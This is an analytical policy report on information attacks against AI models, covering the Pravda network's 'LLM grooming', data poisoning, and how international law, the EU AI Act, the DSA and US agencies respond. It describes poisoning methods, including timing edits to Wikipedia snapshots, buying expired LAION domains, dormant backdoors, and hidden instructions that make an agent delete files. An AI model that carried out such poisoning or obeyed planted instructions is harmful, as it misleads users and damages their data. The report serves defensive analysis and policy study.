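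### What crossing each threshold allows

A state that suffers an armed attack may use necessary and proportionate force in self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. None of Orlia's three operations, as described, would justify such force. A breach of sovereignty or the rule against intervention is still an internationally wrongful act, and the victim may be able to take countermeasures, which are normally unlawful acts that are allowed to make the other state comply with its obligations. Tarnland might, for instance, disable the Orlian server behind the break-in, provided its response was proportionate and did not involve force.

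If Orlia has broken no international rule, Tarnland can only respond in ways that would be lawful anyway, such as exposing the operation, expelling diplomats or imposing sanctions that its existing obligations allow. The dispute over sovereignty therefore affects how a state may respond. After the same break-in, a government that follows France's view may have a right to take countermeasures, while one that follows Britain's has to prove coercion first. Pijpers warns that such ambiguity lets states choose the interpretation that suits their interests.

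Countermeasures also require attribution, so Tarnland has to show that an Orlian agency carried out the operation, or that a company or group did so under Orlia's direction or control. If it blames the wrong state, its countermeasure may itself be unlawful. VIGINUM traced the Pravda network to a company but did not identify the company's client. That evidence alone would not justify countermeasures against Russia, even if publishing the network's articles had broken an international rule.

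Poisoned training data may be even harder to attribute. Conti says poisoning through a human agent is nearly impossible to attribute, which he regards as an advantage. Pleasants notes that a poisoned inspection system that passes defective parts looks like one with an ordinary software fault. Probably only the army that owns the system can investigate, so it needs good records of what went into the model. Even then, the victim of an information operation has to connect it to a harmful outcome, which van Benthem considers especially difficult when the operation works through people's minds.

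An "attack" during an armed conflict has different legal consequences from an "armed attack" under the UN Charter. The party carrying out an attack during a conflict has to distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions, so a broader definition of "attack" gives civilians more protection. Broadening the definition of "armed attack" in peacetime gives states more grounds for using force. Anyone who calls data poisoning an attack should make clear which of the two they mean.

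### The risks of a broad cyber label

Governments may act on a headline about a "cyberattack" even though it has no legal force. Suppose a model that detects missile launches gives a false alarm during a crisis. Its owners can't immediately tell whether the cause is poisoned data, a programming error or an unusual cloud. If they already regard poisoning as an act of cyber conflict, they may retaliate against the country they most suspect. Conti proposes a policy of secretly corrupting rivals' models. If Washington were known to have such a policy, suspicion of the United States would be more reasonable and its denials less believable.

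As a safer first step, a commander can stop using an unreliable AI system before knowing who is responsible. Bobenrieth reports a panel's view that commanders must watch for AI systems behaving in unintended ways and decide whether it is still lawful to use them. Stopping the system is sensible whether the cause is a foreign intelligence service or a careless contractor, and it gives investigators time to find out which.

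A broad label could also cover ordinary speech. Ginsberg includes Israeli restrictions on reporters in Gaza, Gulf states' controls on news and American pressure on satellite companies among the things that distort what AI models learn. He is right that missing information can distort a model's answers. But calling all of this poisoning would put an ally's press rules in the same category as a break-in at a military laboratory, and a label that broad gives little guidance on how to respond.

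Authoritarian governments could make more aggressive use of it. Iran's position on intervention already includes "engineering the public opinions" on the eve of an election, and China holds that no state may allow separatists to use information technology to undermine another state's stability. A government with such views could call an exiled journalist's reporting an attack once chatbots began to repeat it. Democracies face a milder version of the problem. Pijpers notes that the EU drew strong protests, especially from journalists, when it blocked the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in 2022.

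Austria tries to protect speech by distinguishing disinformation campaigns from state representatives' open criticism of another country's human rights record. The distinction is reasonable when the speaker is known, but it is harder to apply to a chatbot's answer, which may combine a foreign minister's public criticism with an invented story from a covert website and name neither source.

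## How the European Union and the United States divide the problem

Few of the known attacks on AI models clearly break international law, so the response depends mostly on domestic law and which agency takes the case. In the EU, several offices can claim part of the problem. Diplomats track the publishers, the AI Act treats poisoned data as a cybersecurity risk, and the rules for online services now cover at least one chatbot. The US government issued detailed advice on poisoned data in May 2025, but that year it also closed or cut back the main federal offices that dealt with foreign influence.

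### What the EU's diplomats count

EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, recorded 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation in 2025. AI-related techniques appeared in 27 per cent of them, and the number of such cases rose from 41 in 2024 to 147. These figures cover every use of AI, including cloned voices, generated articles and machine translation, and do not count LLM grooming separately. The increase is therefore good evidence that propagandists are using AI tools much more, but little evidence of how often they try to influence AI models.

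EEAS's way of collecting incidents would also miss most grooming. Its analysts recorded about 43,000 posts, videos and other pieces of content, 88 per cent of them on X, partly because X's data is easier to get. A chatbot gives its false answers in private conversations that analysts don't see. EEAS also judges that most operations had little effect, because few real people responded to them. Human response is a reasonable measure for a social media campaign, but a chatbot can take its answer from a page that has no human readers.

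AI companies are better placed to notice LLM grooming because they know which pages their crawlers and search tools collect. On 15 April 2026, EU official Chiara Zannini called on them to cooperate to detect it (Bertuzzi, 2026, *Cooperate to detect 'LLM grooming,' EU official tells AI companies*). Her call did not itself oblige them to cooperate, but doing so could help because a network that looks small in one company's data may look much larger when several companies compare theirs.

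### Four responses to a propaganda network

The EEAS has set out what it calls a deterrence playbook, meant to make information manipulation more expensive and less useful for those who run it. The EEAS looks for weak points in the organisations behind an operation, the websites and accounts they use, and the content they publish, and its playbook has four kinds of response.

EU sanctions target people and companies. EU governments must agree unanimously to list someone, and they decide based on intelligence and diplomatic judgement, without a criminal trial. A listing can freeze assets, ban travel and stop EU companies from supplying services such as hosting or advertising. The EEAS counts about 150 people and organisations listed for information manipulation under the sanctions regime for Ukraine, 12 under the one for Belarus and more than 50 under a newer one for Russian destabilising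 activities. Those listed include TigerWeb, the company behind the Pravda network, and John Mark Dougan, the American who spoke in Moscow about influencing future AI.

Law enforcement can respond to an information attack only if it involves a crime. EEAS's list of possible offences, which vary between member states, includes altering or deleting data and "sabotaging an algorithm". These might cover an intruder who changes a training dataset, but they fit a false article on the author's own website much less well. The EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems makes interference with data a crime only if it is intentional and "without right", and publishers are generally entitled to put text on their own sites.

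Digital regulation works through online services, which can remove fake accounts, stop paying the people who run them or show their posts to fewer users. The EEAS gives the example of TikTok, which disrupted more than 13,000 inauthentic accounts active during Moldova's 2025 elections. These measures are harder to apply to grooming because the operators of a propaganda network don't need an account with an AI company. The nearest equivalent is for the company to drop the network's sites from its search results and training data.

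The last response, resilience, includes media literacy and publicly exposing operations. EEAS accepts that exposure alone doesn't stop them, as the Pravda network's growth shows. But exposure probably works better against grooming than against most propaganda, because an AI company can block every site on a published list, while millions of readers would each have to remember it.

### Data poisoning in the AI Act

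The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, treats data poisoning as a cybersecurity problem. *Recital 76* (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), one of the act's explanatory passages, gives poisoned training data as an example of how a cyberattack can exploit an AI system. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties. The binding rule is *Article 15* (official text from the AI Act Service Desk), which requires high-risk AI systems to withstand "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, their developers must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning.

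It is debatable whether this wording covers grooming. Propagandists are free to publish on their own sites, but nobody has authorised them to change an AI system's outputs, so they could count as "unauthorised third parties". It is harder to say whether they are "exploiting system vulnerabilities". A company could argue that a crawler that copies public pages is working as intended. A regulator could reply that a system is vulnerable if its developer knows people plant text for crawlers and does nothing to filter it.

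In either case, Article 15 puts duties on developers, not attackers. It can require a company to defend itself against the Pravda network, but it doesn't make anything the network does illegal.

The article also covers only high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and policing. The act's high-risk list includes AI intended to influence elections or voting behaviour, but a general chatbot that gives a voter a wrong answer was not built for that purpose. Developers of high-risk systems don't have to comply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that amendments in July 2026 postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, cites delays in preparing technical standards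 and setting up national authorities. One standard still in draft, *prEN 18282*, covers the cybersecurity of high-risk systems, including data poisoning.

The models behind popular chatbots come under separate rules for general-purpose AI. The act calls the most capable of them "models with systemic risk". For these, Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* lists duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office and provide adequate cybersecurity. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

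Neither the cybersecurity duty in Article 55 nor the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 115* mentions data poisoning. The recital lists leaks, theft, unauthorised access and cyberattacks, and suggests securing datasets among other things. A lawyer could argue that the duty covers poisoning, because another recital counts poisoning as a kind of cyberattack and Recital 115 expects developers to defend against cyberattacks. This argument is strong for a break-in to a company's dataset but weaker for false articles on the open web, because nearly all the examples in Recital 115 involve something getting out of the company or somebody getting in.

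The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025), which companies can follow to show that they comply, has the same limitation. According to a summary by ASIS, an association of security professionals, developers should check training data "for indications of tampering". This check is one of four measures against insider threats, alongside background checks on staff. It is suited to catching an engineer who secretly changes labels on a company server, but it would miss a Pravda article that a crawler had copied exactly, because nobody tampered with the copy.

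The code also lists "harmful manipulation" as a systemic risk, meaning the use of a model to distort what large numbers of people believe or do. This is closer to what a propagandist wants from grooming. However, the code mainly addresses a model's own ability to persuade and deceive people, not outsiders who feed the model false stories.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) offers a more direct way to deal with chatbots' answers. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) describes this as a first for an AI chatbot. The threshold is 45 million average monthly users in the EU, and Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* puts ChatGPT's search function at around 159 million.

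ChatGPT was already subject to the DSA's general rules for search engines. By January 2027, OpenAI must also assess and reduce the risks its service poses, including those to elections, public security and fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. It will need independent audits and can be fined up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover for a breach.

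Article 34 of the DSA requires these assessments to consider "intentional manipulation" of the service. That phrase describes LLM grooming better than anything in the AI Act, although the EU adopted the DSA shortly before ChatGPT's release. The dispute over classification hardly matters to OpenAI for this purpose, because the company can assess the risk without knowing who is behind a network or deciding whether its conduct is a cyber operation.

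The designation clearly covers a false claim that ChatGPT retrieves from a web page, but only arguably covers the same claim if the model learned it in training. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) had already examined how the DSA could apply to ChatGPT. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can search the web. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that the chat function doesn't necessarily search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think OpenAI may still have to assess the chat function as a "related system", and that the assessment should cover training data as well as how ChatGPT ranks and cites sources. This reading is reasonable, but the Commission has yet to test it.

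The DSA will also let approved researchers request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the non-profit AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to study how Google's AI Overviews affect news sites. Outside auditors have had to guess how often people ask ChatGPT about topics that fall into data voids, and similar data could show the actual frequency.

Other assistants may follow, because the Commission looks at what a service does, not what its maker calls it. The Commission supervises ChatGPT under the DSA with the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the 2026 amendments also put the AI Office in charge of most AI systems a company builds on its own model, and of those in very large search engines. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so the Commission has most of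 the power over ChatGPT's answers under both laws.

| EU rule | Who has to comply | Does it cover poisoned or planted text? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Developers of high-risk systems | Yes, it names data poisoning | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Not by name, only through a general cybersecurity duty | In force and enforceable |
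| DSA, extra duties for the largest services | OpenAI, for ChatGPT | Yes, as manipulation of the service, at least for search | Due by January 2027 |

### Whether bans on Russian outlets bind AI companies

The EU banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in March 2022 and has since banned others. The regulation forbids operators to "broadcast or to enable, facilitate or otherwise contribute to broadcast" the outlets' content by any means. Its examples include satellite, internet providers and video-sharing sites, but not AI models, which few people used for news at the time.

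There is a good argument that the ban covers AI search. In 2022 the Commission interpreted it as requiring search engines to remove RT and Sputnik from their results in the EU, and it now classes ChatGPT as a search engine. An assistant that links to an RT article helps readers find it in much the same way as a list of search results. Links to sanctioned sources, like those found in the ISD and Latvian audits, could therefore put AI companies in breach of the ban.

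The argument is weaker when an assistant uses RT's reporting without a link, and weakest when a model learned RT's wording in training. "Broadcast" would then have to cover a paraphrase that nobody at RT wrote and that may combine several sources. Tilde, the Latvian developer of TildeOpen, cautiously removed sanctioned sites from its training data. The EEAS says sanctions bind private companies and can restrict services including hosting, cloud services and content distribution, but it doesn't address AI developers.

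The measures against TigerWeb freeze its assets and forbid others to give it money or economic resources. Citing a Pravda page in a chatbot's answer doesn't pay TigerWeb anything, so the citation alone is probably not a breach. But Pravda sites republish RT articles, and an AI company that knowingly showed those articles to Europeans might still be helping RT evade its ban. Member states enforce sanctions, so they could reach different answers unless the Commission or the courts settle the question.

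### American advice and closed offices

American agencies offer at least as much technical guidance as the EU. *AI Data Security*, the May 2025 guidance from the NSA, CISA, the FBI and their foreign partners, covers poisoned data from purchase to deployment. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning*, published in March 2025, gives developers a common vocabulary for attacks on AI. It sorts attacks partly by what the attacker wants to damage, such as a system's availability, integrity or the privacy of its data. It covers poisoned training data and text planted in documents that a model retrieves.

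Both documents are voluntary, and neither depends much on the attacker's identity. An engineer can apply the same defences against a foreign intelligence service, a competitor or a student. This approach is sensible in a security manual, but it leaves the government's response to other offices.

During 2025 the Trump administration closed most of the offices that specialised in foreign influence. In February the attorney general, Pam Bondi, disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, and CISA put staff who had worked on election disinformation on leave. In April the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, closed his department's office for countering "foreign information manipulation and interference", whose name used the EU's term. In August the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced she would dissolve the Foreign Malign Influence Center and move its main functions elsewhere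 in the intelligence agencies.

The closures left in place the criminal law and the president's power to impose sanctions, which the Treasury had used in December 2024 against a Moscow group that it accused of making election disinformation with AI tools. Intelligence agencies may still track Russian propaganda. But the government lost the offices whose job was to coordinate this work, warn the public and deal with foreign partners.

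This also weakens the technical advice, which relies on knowing where data came from. A digital signature can show that an article came from a particular website, but not whether a foreign government secretly runs the site, which a developer needs to know before deciding whether to trust the article. The State Department's earlier Global Engagement Center published this kind of information, including a 2020 report on websites it regarded as Russian proxies. American developers can still get it from VIGINUM, EEAS or private researchers.

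### One false answer in two systems

Suppose that Harle, the small town with the false notice about its polling stations, is in an EU country. Three weeks before an election, a local reporter asks Wren, an invented AI assistant, where people in the east of the town can vote. Wren replies that the polling stations there have closed and cites four websites. The sites share a design, and nobody can tell who owns them. Wren searches the web, has 60 million monthly users in the EU and is subject to the DSA's strictest rules.

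The reporter can tell the election office, which can publish a notice and ask Wren's developer to correct the answer. She can also complain to her country's Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority for the DSA. The coordinator can pass the complaint to the regulator where the developer is based. The Commission can demand documents from the developer and ask how Wren chooses its sources. If national law makes false voting information illegal, a court or another authority can order its removal.

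The EEAS or the national government can investigate the four sites and warn other member states. If they identify the owner, sanctions become possible, but not before the vote. TigerWeb's sanctions listing, for example, came 17 months after VIGINUM first exposed the Pravda network. Police can act if there was an offence. The national cybersecurity agency will probably decline the case because nobody has broken into a computer system.

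The developer has to assess and reduce risks to elections, including the risk that people will manipulate Wren. Commission guidelines from 2024 recommend that very large services base AI answers about elections on reliable sources, such as election authorities, and warn users about possible mistakes. But the DSA sets no deadline for correcting a single false answer, and enforcement is slow, so in practice the election office depends on the developer answering its email. The Commission opened its first formal DSA investigation, into X, in December 2023 and imposed a fine two years later.

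Now suppose that Harle is in the United States. The reporter can still tell the local election office, which can publish a notice and write to the developer. In the 2020 election, the office could also have gone to CISA, which forwarded election officials' reports of false voting information to social media companies. CISA had stopped doing this by 2022, well before the closures. The FBI team that would have looked for a foreign link is gone, and so is the State Department office that could have compared the four sites with networks abroad.

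Federal prosecutors may still have a case. In 2023 a jury convicted Douglass Mackey, an American, of conspiring against people's right to vote. He had posted images telling Hillary Clinton's supporters to vote by text message. An appeals court overturned the conviction in July 2025 because prosecutors had not proved that he knowingly joined a conspiracy. Prosecuting unknown website owners, who may be abroad, would be even harder.

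Wren's developer has far fewer legal duties in the United States. No federal law corresponds to the AI Act or the DSA. The Federal Trade Commission can act if a company deceives customers about its product, but a company hasn't necessarily deceived them just because its chatbot is misinformed. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, but lawmakers wrote it for catastrophic harm and loss of control over a model, not for wrong answers about polling stations.

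The American response changes if one of the four pages contains a hidden instruction that makes Wren delete users' files. The federal computer crime statute covers anyone who knowingly transmits "a program, information, code, or command" and intentionally causes damage without authorisation. It defines damage to include harm to the integrity or availability of data. The FBI investigates such crimes, CISA can warn other organisations, and the NIST taxonomy names the method.

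| What the reporter finds | Who can act in the EU | Who can act in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Websites repeat a false notice and Wren finds them | The Commission and national DSA regulators, EEAS, and police if there is an offence | Local and state officials, and federal prosecutors in a few cases |
| A hidden instruction makes Wren delete files | Police and cybersecurity agencies, as well as the Commission | The FBI and CISA |
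| An intruder has changed the election office's own page | Police and cybersecurity agencies | The FBI and CISA |

In the United States, the label can therefore determine whether any federal agency is responsible, so officials and researchers have an incentive to call propaganda a cyberattack, the label most likely to get a response. But calling the Harle notice a cyberattack would send it to intrusion specialists, who would have no intrusion to investigate. In the EU, the label affects which office responds first more than whether any office responds. The greater risk there is that each office handles its own part of the problem while the chatbot keeps giving the same answer.

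### Free speech and rules about behaviour

American officials closed the offices deliberately. Rubio accused the State Department's office of helping to silence and censor Americans. Its predecessor was supposed to counter foreign propaganda, but had also given small grants to the Global Disinformation Index and NewsGuard. Conservative news sites complained that those organisations' ratings had lost them advertising. Whether or not that complaint was justified, an office with a foreign mission can affect domestic speech, because the companies and researchers that deal with foreign propaganda often deal with domestic speech too.

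The constitutional objection goes back to *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. They had a right to receive it without putting their names on a government list. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the court held that officials may not pressure private companies into punishing speech that the officials dislike. An agency would risk breaking that rule if it told an AI company to stop citing certain websites while hinting that its government contracts were at risk, though the company could drop the same websites on its own initiative.

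It is less clear how the First Amendment protects a chatbot's answer. In May 2025, in a lawsuit against the companion service Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech. But even if a model has no right to speak, its users may have a right to receive information from it, so regulators can't avoid a First Amendment objection by pointing out that a machine wrote the text.

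The EEAS replies that governments can restrict behaviour without judging opinions. It writes that sanctions do not "regulate content creation or criminalise speech", and that police act against unlawful conduct linked to an operation rather than against narratives. On this view, officials can pursue fake accounts, hidden funding, impersonation and break-ins whatever the message.

This approach works well for several of the methods used against AI models. A hidden instruction that makes an agent delete files is objectionable whatever page it is on. A regulator can enforce a rule against impersonating an election office without taking sides on the war in Ukraine. American law also leaves some room for rules on voting information. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court wrote that it did not doubt that states may ban messages meant to mislead voters about voting procedures.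 The false notice in Harle would be a good example of such a message.

The reply works less well for the Pravda network. It mostly republishes other outlets' articles, as lawful news aggregators do, but it differs from them in its concealed operator and pro-Russian slant. A rule against concealment would not restrict the slant, but investigators would have to find the operator before it could be enforced. The EU's own measures also restrict more than behaviour. Its ban on RT covers everything RT broadcasts, true or false. The EU's General Court upheld the ban for RT France in July 2022 as a proportionate and temporary response to propaganda for the war, but it still restricts what people can watch.

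The DSA's duty to reduce risks to elections could have a similar effect without a ban. It doesn't require OpenAI to suppress particular opinions, but a company facing a fine of up to 6 per cent of turnover may decide it is safest to refuse questions about Ukraine or stop using small independent websites. This would reduce false answers but also remove true ones, particularly where there is little local reporting.

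A duty to name the owner of a state-controlled source, like the labels ISD recommends, would be easier to defend. American courts allow the government to require some factual disclosures in commercial speech. A company might argue that answers about news are not commercial speech and that "state-controlled" is a disputed judgement. The second argument would be weak for TASS, which the Russian state openly owns, and stronger for an outlet whose links to a government are only suspected.

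## The argument for a new category of threat

The European and American offices that now share responsibility for information attacks on AI models leave gaps between them. A separate category for these attacks could be one way to close those gaps. Shay Hershkovitz and Didier Danet have both proposed one. They argue that the attacks work differently from hacking and from propaganda, so a government that uses either label will look for the wrong things.

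### A building with three storeys

Hershkovitz thinks that security officials and engineers misunderstand each other when they discuss AI. To connect them, he proposes a "three-story building" model, which combines the levels of war in military doctrine with the layers of software in engineering. The ground floor is data, meaning what a developer collects, where it comes from and how it is checked. The middle floor is the algorithm, including the training methods and the model's weights. The top floor is the application, where a person or an institution uses the model's output.

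A fault in one layer can spread to the others. If someone plants the false notice about polling stations in Harle, the text first enters a dataset, then slightly changes a model's weights, and finally leads a voter to stay home. Hershkovitz concentrates on the lowest layer because he thinks national security officials overlook it. He also borrows an idea from cloud computing, where the provider and the customer are responsible for securing different layers. In the Harle example, whoever maintains the dataset could remove the notice, the developer could retrain the model, and the company running the chatbot could make it look up polling places.

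Hershkovitz argues that poisoning belongs in a separate category because it needs neither the access of a cyber operation nor the audience of an influence operation. He adds that a manipulation can lie dormant until a crisis or a chosen trigger activates it. An attacker could therefore prepare the effect in advance, and defenders could never be sure that a model was clean.

His four main cases don't show all of this happening. The first is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that internet trolls taught to post offensive messages in 2016. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) recalls that Microsoft shut it down after only 16 hours, so its corruption did not lie dormant. Two others come from research. In one, researchers showed how an attacker could tamper with training data from Wikipedia and from LAION, a public collection of links to images. In the other, researchers corrupted data behind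 a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. The last is the Pravda network, and nobody has established that it changed a commercial model's weights.

Hershkovitz calls data poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability", but he also writes that attacks on the training of deployed language models remain "largely theoretical". Both can be true, because the first statement covers many kinds of AI system and includes the poisoning of text that a model retrieves. The second is more relevant to a government deciding whether propaganda in training data needs its own office.

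### Where Danet draws the line

Danet distinguishes LLM grooming, which floods open sources with false narratives, from the poisoning of curated datasets. He argues that grooming goes beyond traditional information warfare because a model absorbs the narratives statistically and repeats them as if they were facts.

Curated and open sources are hard to separate, because an article posted publicly corrupts a curated dataset once it gets through the developer's filters. The word "cognitive" is also ambiguous. It can refer to what people come to believe, in which case it describes an influence operation, or to what a model has learned, in which case it is a metaphor for a change in a computer system that security engineers already call a loss of integrity.

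Danet uses "LLM grooming" in two senses. The narrow sense covers text that contaminates training data before a model's release, and the broader sense also includes malicious prompts and attacks that exploit retrieval after release. He writes that the Pravda network had already "measurably" contaminated major Western models. However, the audits measured the models' answers, and an answer rarely shows whether a claim came from training.

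The two proposals produce different categories.

| Case | Hershkovitz's "data poisoning" | Danet's "LLM grooming" |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer secretly relabels an army's training pictures | Yes | No |
| A propaganda network floods the web and a model learns its claims in training | Yes | Yes |
| A chatbot retrieves one of the network's articles | Yes in his summary, but his formal definition covers only training | Only in the broader sense |
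| Someone manipulates a released chatbot with a malicious prompt | No | Only in the broader sense |

The first row is a problem for Hershkovitz's argument because his category includes dishonest insiders and people who tamper with finished models, most of whom need some kind of access. His claim that poisoning needs no access is true of planted web pages but not of everything in the category.

### Five premises

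The argument is easier to test in its best form, which concerns text that someone plants on the public web for an AI model to learn or retrieve. It then has five premises:

1. The attacker doesn't break into anything.
2. The planted text has no direct human audience.
3. One source can reach many users through a model.
4. The effect may come long after the attacker has finished.
5. The damage is hard to repair.

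Even if all five premises are true, they don't show that the threat needs its own category. Radio also gave propagandists a new way to reach people, and governments still called what they broadcast propaganda. The argument needs a further premise, that the method is different enough to make existing responses ineffective.

Hershkovitz accepts that "the underlying phenomenon is not new". His precedents include ideological editing campaigns on Wikipedia, the manipulation of search rankings, and coordinated posting to make an opinion look popular. He thinks language models have greatly increased an old risk. InCyber's *Cognitive warfare and the brutalization of the information arena* makes a similar point, that AI changed the scale, precision and point of entry of information attacks but did not create them.

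### Text that nobody was meant to read

The first premise distinguishes planted text from hacking but not from propaganda, which doesn't require breaking into a system either. The argument for a new category therefore depends mostly on the second premise.

People have written for machines since at least the early years of web search. Operators of "link farms" publish large numbers of pages just to link to another site, so that search engines will rank that site higher. They don't care whether anyone reads the pages. Graf and colleagues call crawlers the "readers" of planted comments, a description that fits a link farm's audience equally well. The Global Disinformation Index likewise regards data voids as an old weakness of search engines that language models now share.

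Even before chatbots, search engines sometimes showed people false claims directly. In 2018, days before a primary election, Google's information box for the California Republican Party listed "Nazism" as one of its ideologies. Google blamed vandalism on Wikipedia. The vandal had no access to Google's systems, and people could read the false claim without opening the Wikipedia article. Google could correct the box without anyone having to define a new kind of threat. The case is a counterexample to a reply that a defender of the new category could make, that search engines at least sent people to a page they could judge for themselves.

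Even when people see the pages, they don't always notice manipulation. In experiments published in 2015, which Hershkovitz cites, Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson showed undecided voters search results ranked to favour one candidate. The rankings could shift the voters' preferences by 20 per cent or more, and the researchers could disguise the bias so that people showed no awareness of it.

AI summaries make people less likely to see the original page. According to the Global Disinformation Index, 60 per cent of searches end without a click. But chatbot users still see the false claim, even if they never see its source. A voter who reads in an AI answer that Harle's polling stations have closed is as exposed to the lie as one who reads it on social media. Exposure disappears only when a machine acts on the claim without showing it to anyone, as an AI agent might.

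### One source and many readers

The best precedent for the third premise is a Soviet story about AIDS. In July 1983 *Patriot*, a pro-Soviet newspaper in India, published an anonymous letter claiming that the American military had created the disease. Few people outside India read the paper, but it gave the story a source that was not obviously Soviet. A Moscow weekly repeated the claim in October 1985 and cited *Patriot*. By the end of 1987 the story had appeared in more than 80 countries.

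The methods that Demos calls "RAG poisoning" work in much the same way, but the false stories appear on credible-looking sites instead of in the Indian newspaper. People sometimes still help to pass the stories on, as when Wikipedia's editors cite Pravda sites.

Deceiving experts can spread a claim just as widely. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, British-run double agents and false radio traffic led German intelligence to report a nonexistent army in south-east England. Commanders who never saw the raw reports then kept troops near Calais to meet it. Decades later, an Iraqi in Germany, code-named Curveball, invented a story about mobile laboratories for biological weapons, apparently for his own reasons. American military intelligence circulated almost 100 reports from him, and the United States used the story to justify invading Iraq in 2003.

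Hershkovitz makes a stronger point about AI when he describes a "shared distortion between machines and people". An analyst who doubts a chatbot's answer may check it on Wikipedia, where the chatbot's developer also got its training text. Suppose that an AI answer, an encyclopedia and a news site are each wrong about a particular kind of fact 5 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together very rarely:

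0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or 0.0125%

If three sources copy the same page and that page is wrong 5 per cent of the time, they will all be wrong together 5 per cent of the time, 400 times as often as three independent sources with the same error rate. Their agreement therefore gives the analyst almost no extra evidence. Intelligence services have long called this problem, in which one source looks like several, circular reporting. AI makes it harder to spot because a trained model can't show which page it learned a claim from.

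### Delayed effects and difficult repairs

Delay can mean the time between planting a text and seeing its effect, or the time a backdoor stays dormant before its trigger appears. As an example of the first, the Moscow weekly picked up the AIDS story more than two years after it was planted, and a developer may take just as long to train a new model on a false article. The second has no close equivalent in propaganda, but it resembles the hacker's "logic bomb", malicious code that stays inactive in a system until a set date or event.

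Hershkovitz also mentions dormant effects that appear in a crisis, and these need no technical trigger. Suppose someone publishes a false report that the dam above Harle failed a safety test years ago. Hardly anyone asks about the dam, so the claim does no harm. Then a flood warning prompts the whole town to ask chatbots about the dam, and the false report may be the only source the chatbots find. A false web page could have had the same delayed effect in 2005. Data voids are enough to explain this sort of dormancy, and the defence is for the dam's operator to publish its real safety record before anyone needs it.

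These attacks are also hard to detect. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) cites an experiment in which misinformation replaced as little as 0.001 per cent of the tokens in medical training data. The resulting models gave measurably more harmful answers but still passed the standard tests. A hospital could therefore use such a model for months without knowing anything was wrong.

The fifth premise holds for training data but mostly fails for retrieval, since a search company can drop the page. Models are also easier to repair than people in one respect, because a developer can replace a model for every user at once. The companies have already replaced the chatbots audited in spring 2025. There was no such remedy for people who had read the false story about AIDS in the 1980s, and many people went on believing it after the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service admitted the Soviet role in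 1992. However, a new model may still learn the same false claim as the old one if the page remains online.

### Whether the combination is new

The table compares the precedents with two attacks on AI.

| | No break-in | No direct audience | Reaches many through one source | Delayed effect | Hard to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link farms | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rarely | No |
| The "Nazism" entry | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No |
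| The AIDS story | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Curveball's reports | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A planted page that a chatbot retrieves | Yes | Often | Yes | Sometimes | Usually not |
| Planted text that a model learns | Yes | Often | Yes | Yes | Yes |

This combination of features is older than language models. The AIDS story comes close to having all five, and Curveball's reports arguably do. Nobody concluded that either case required a category separate from propaganda and intelligence failure.

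Information attacks on AI models are new mainly because the intermediary is a crawler. An editor has to believe a story, or at least want to print it, and an analyst can ask who the source is, but a crawler collects text without either check. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* suggests that models may take in even more of a troll farm's output than people do, because people lose interest in repetitive or obviously fabricated text. However, filters discard most planted comments and developers often remove repeated text, which reduces the attacker's advantage.

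Wikipedia offers a better example of something new. For about a decade, until 2020, a group of administrators slanted the Croatian-language edition towards far-right accounts of history. Readers saw the distorted articles, and other editors could eventually correct them. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues described a different way to exploit the site, which Hershkovitz uses as a research case. Wikipedia regularly publishes a complete copy of its articles, which many developers use to train AI models. An attacker who can predict when the copying program will reach an article can insert a false sentence just beforehand. If a volunteer deletes the sentence five minutes later, human readers see a correct article again, but the false sentence remains in the copy.

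The LAION case is similar. The collection lists the web addresses of pictures, which each developer downloads separately. Some addresses are on domains whose owners have stopped paying for them. An attacker can buy such a domain and put up different pictures without changing the list that everyone trusts. Carlini and colleagues estimated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01 per cent of the collection in 2022.

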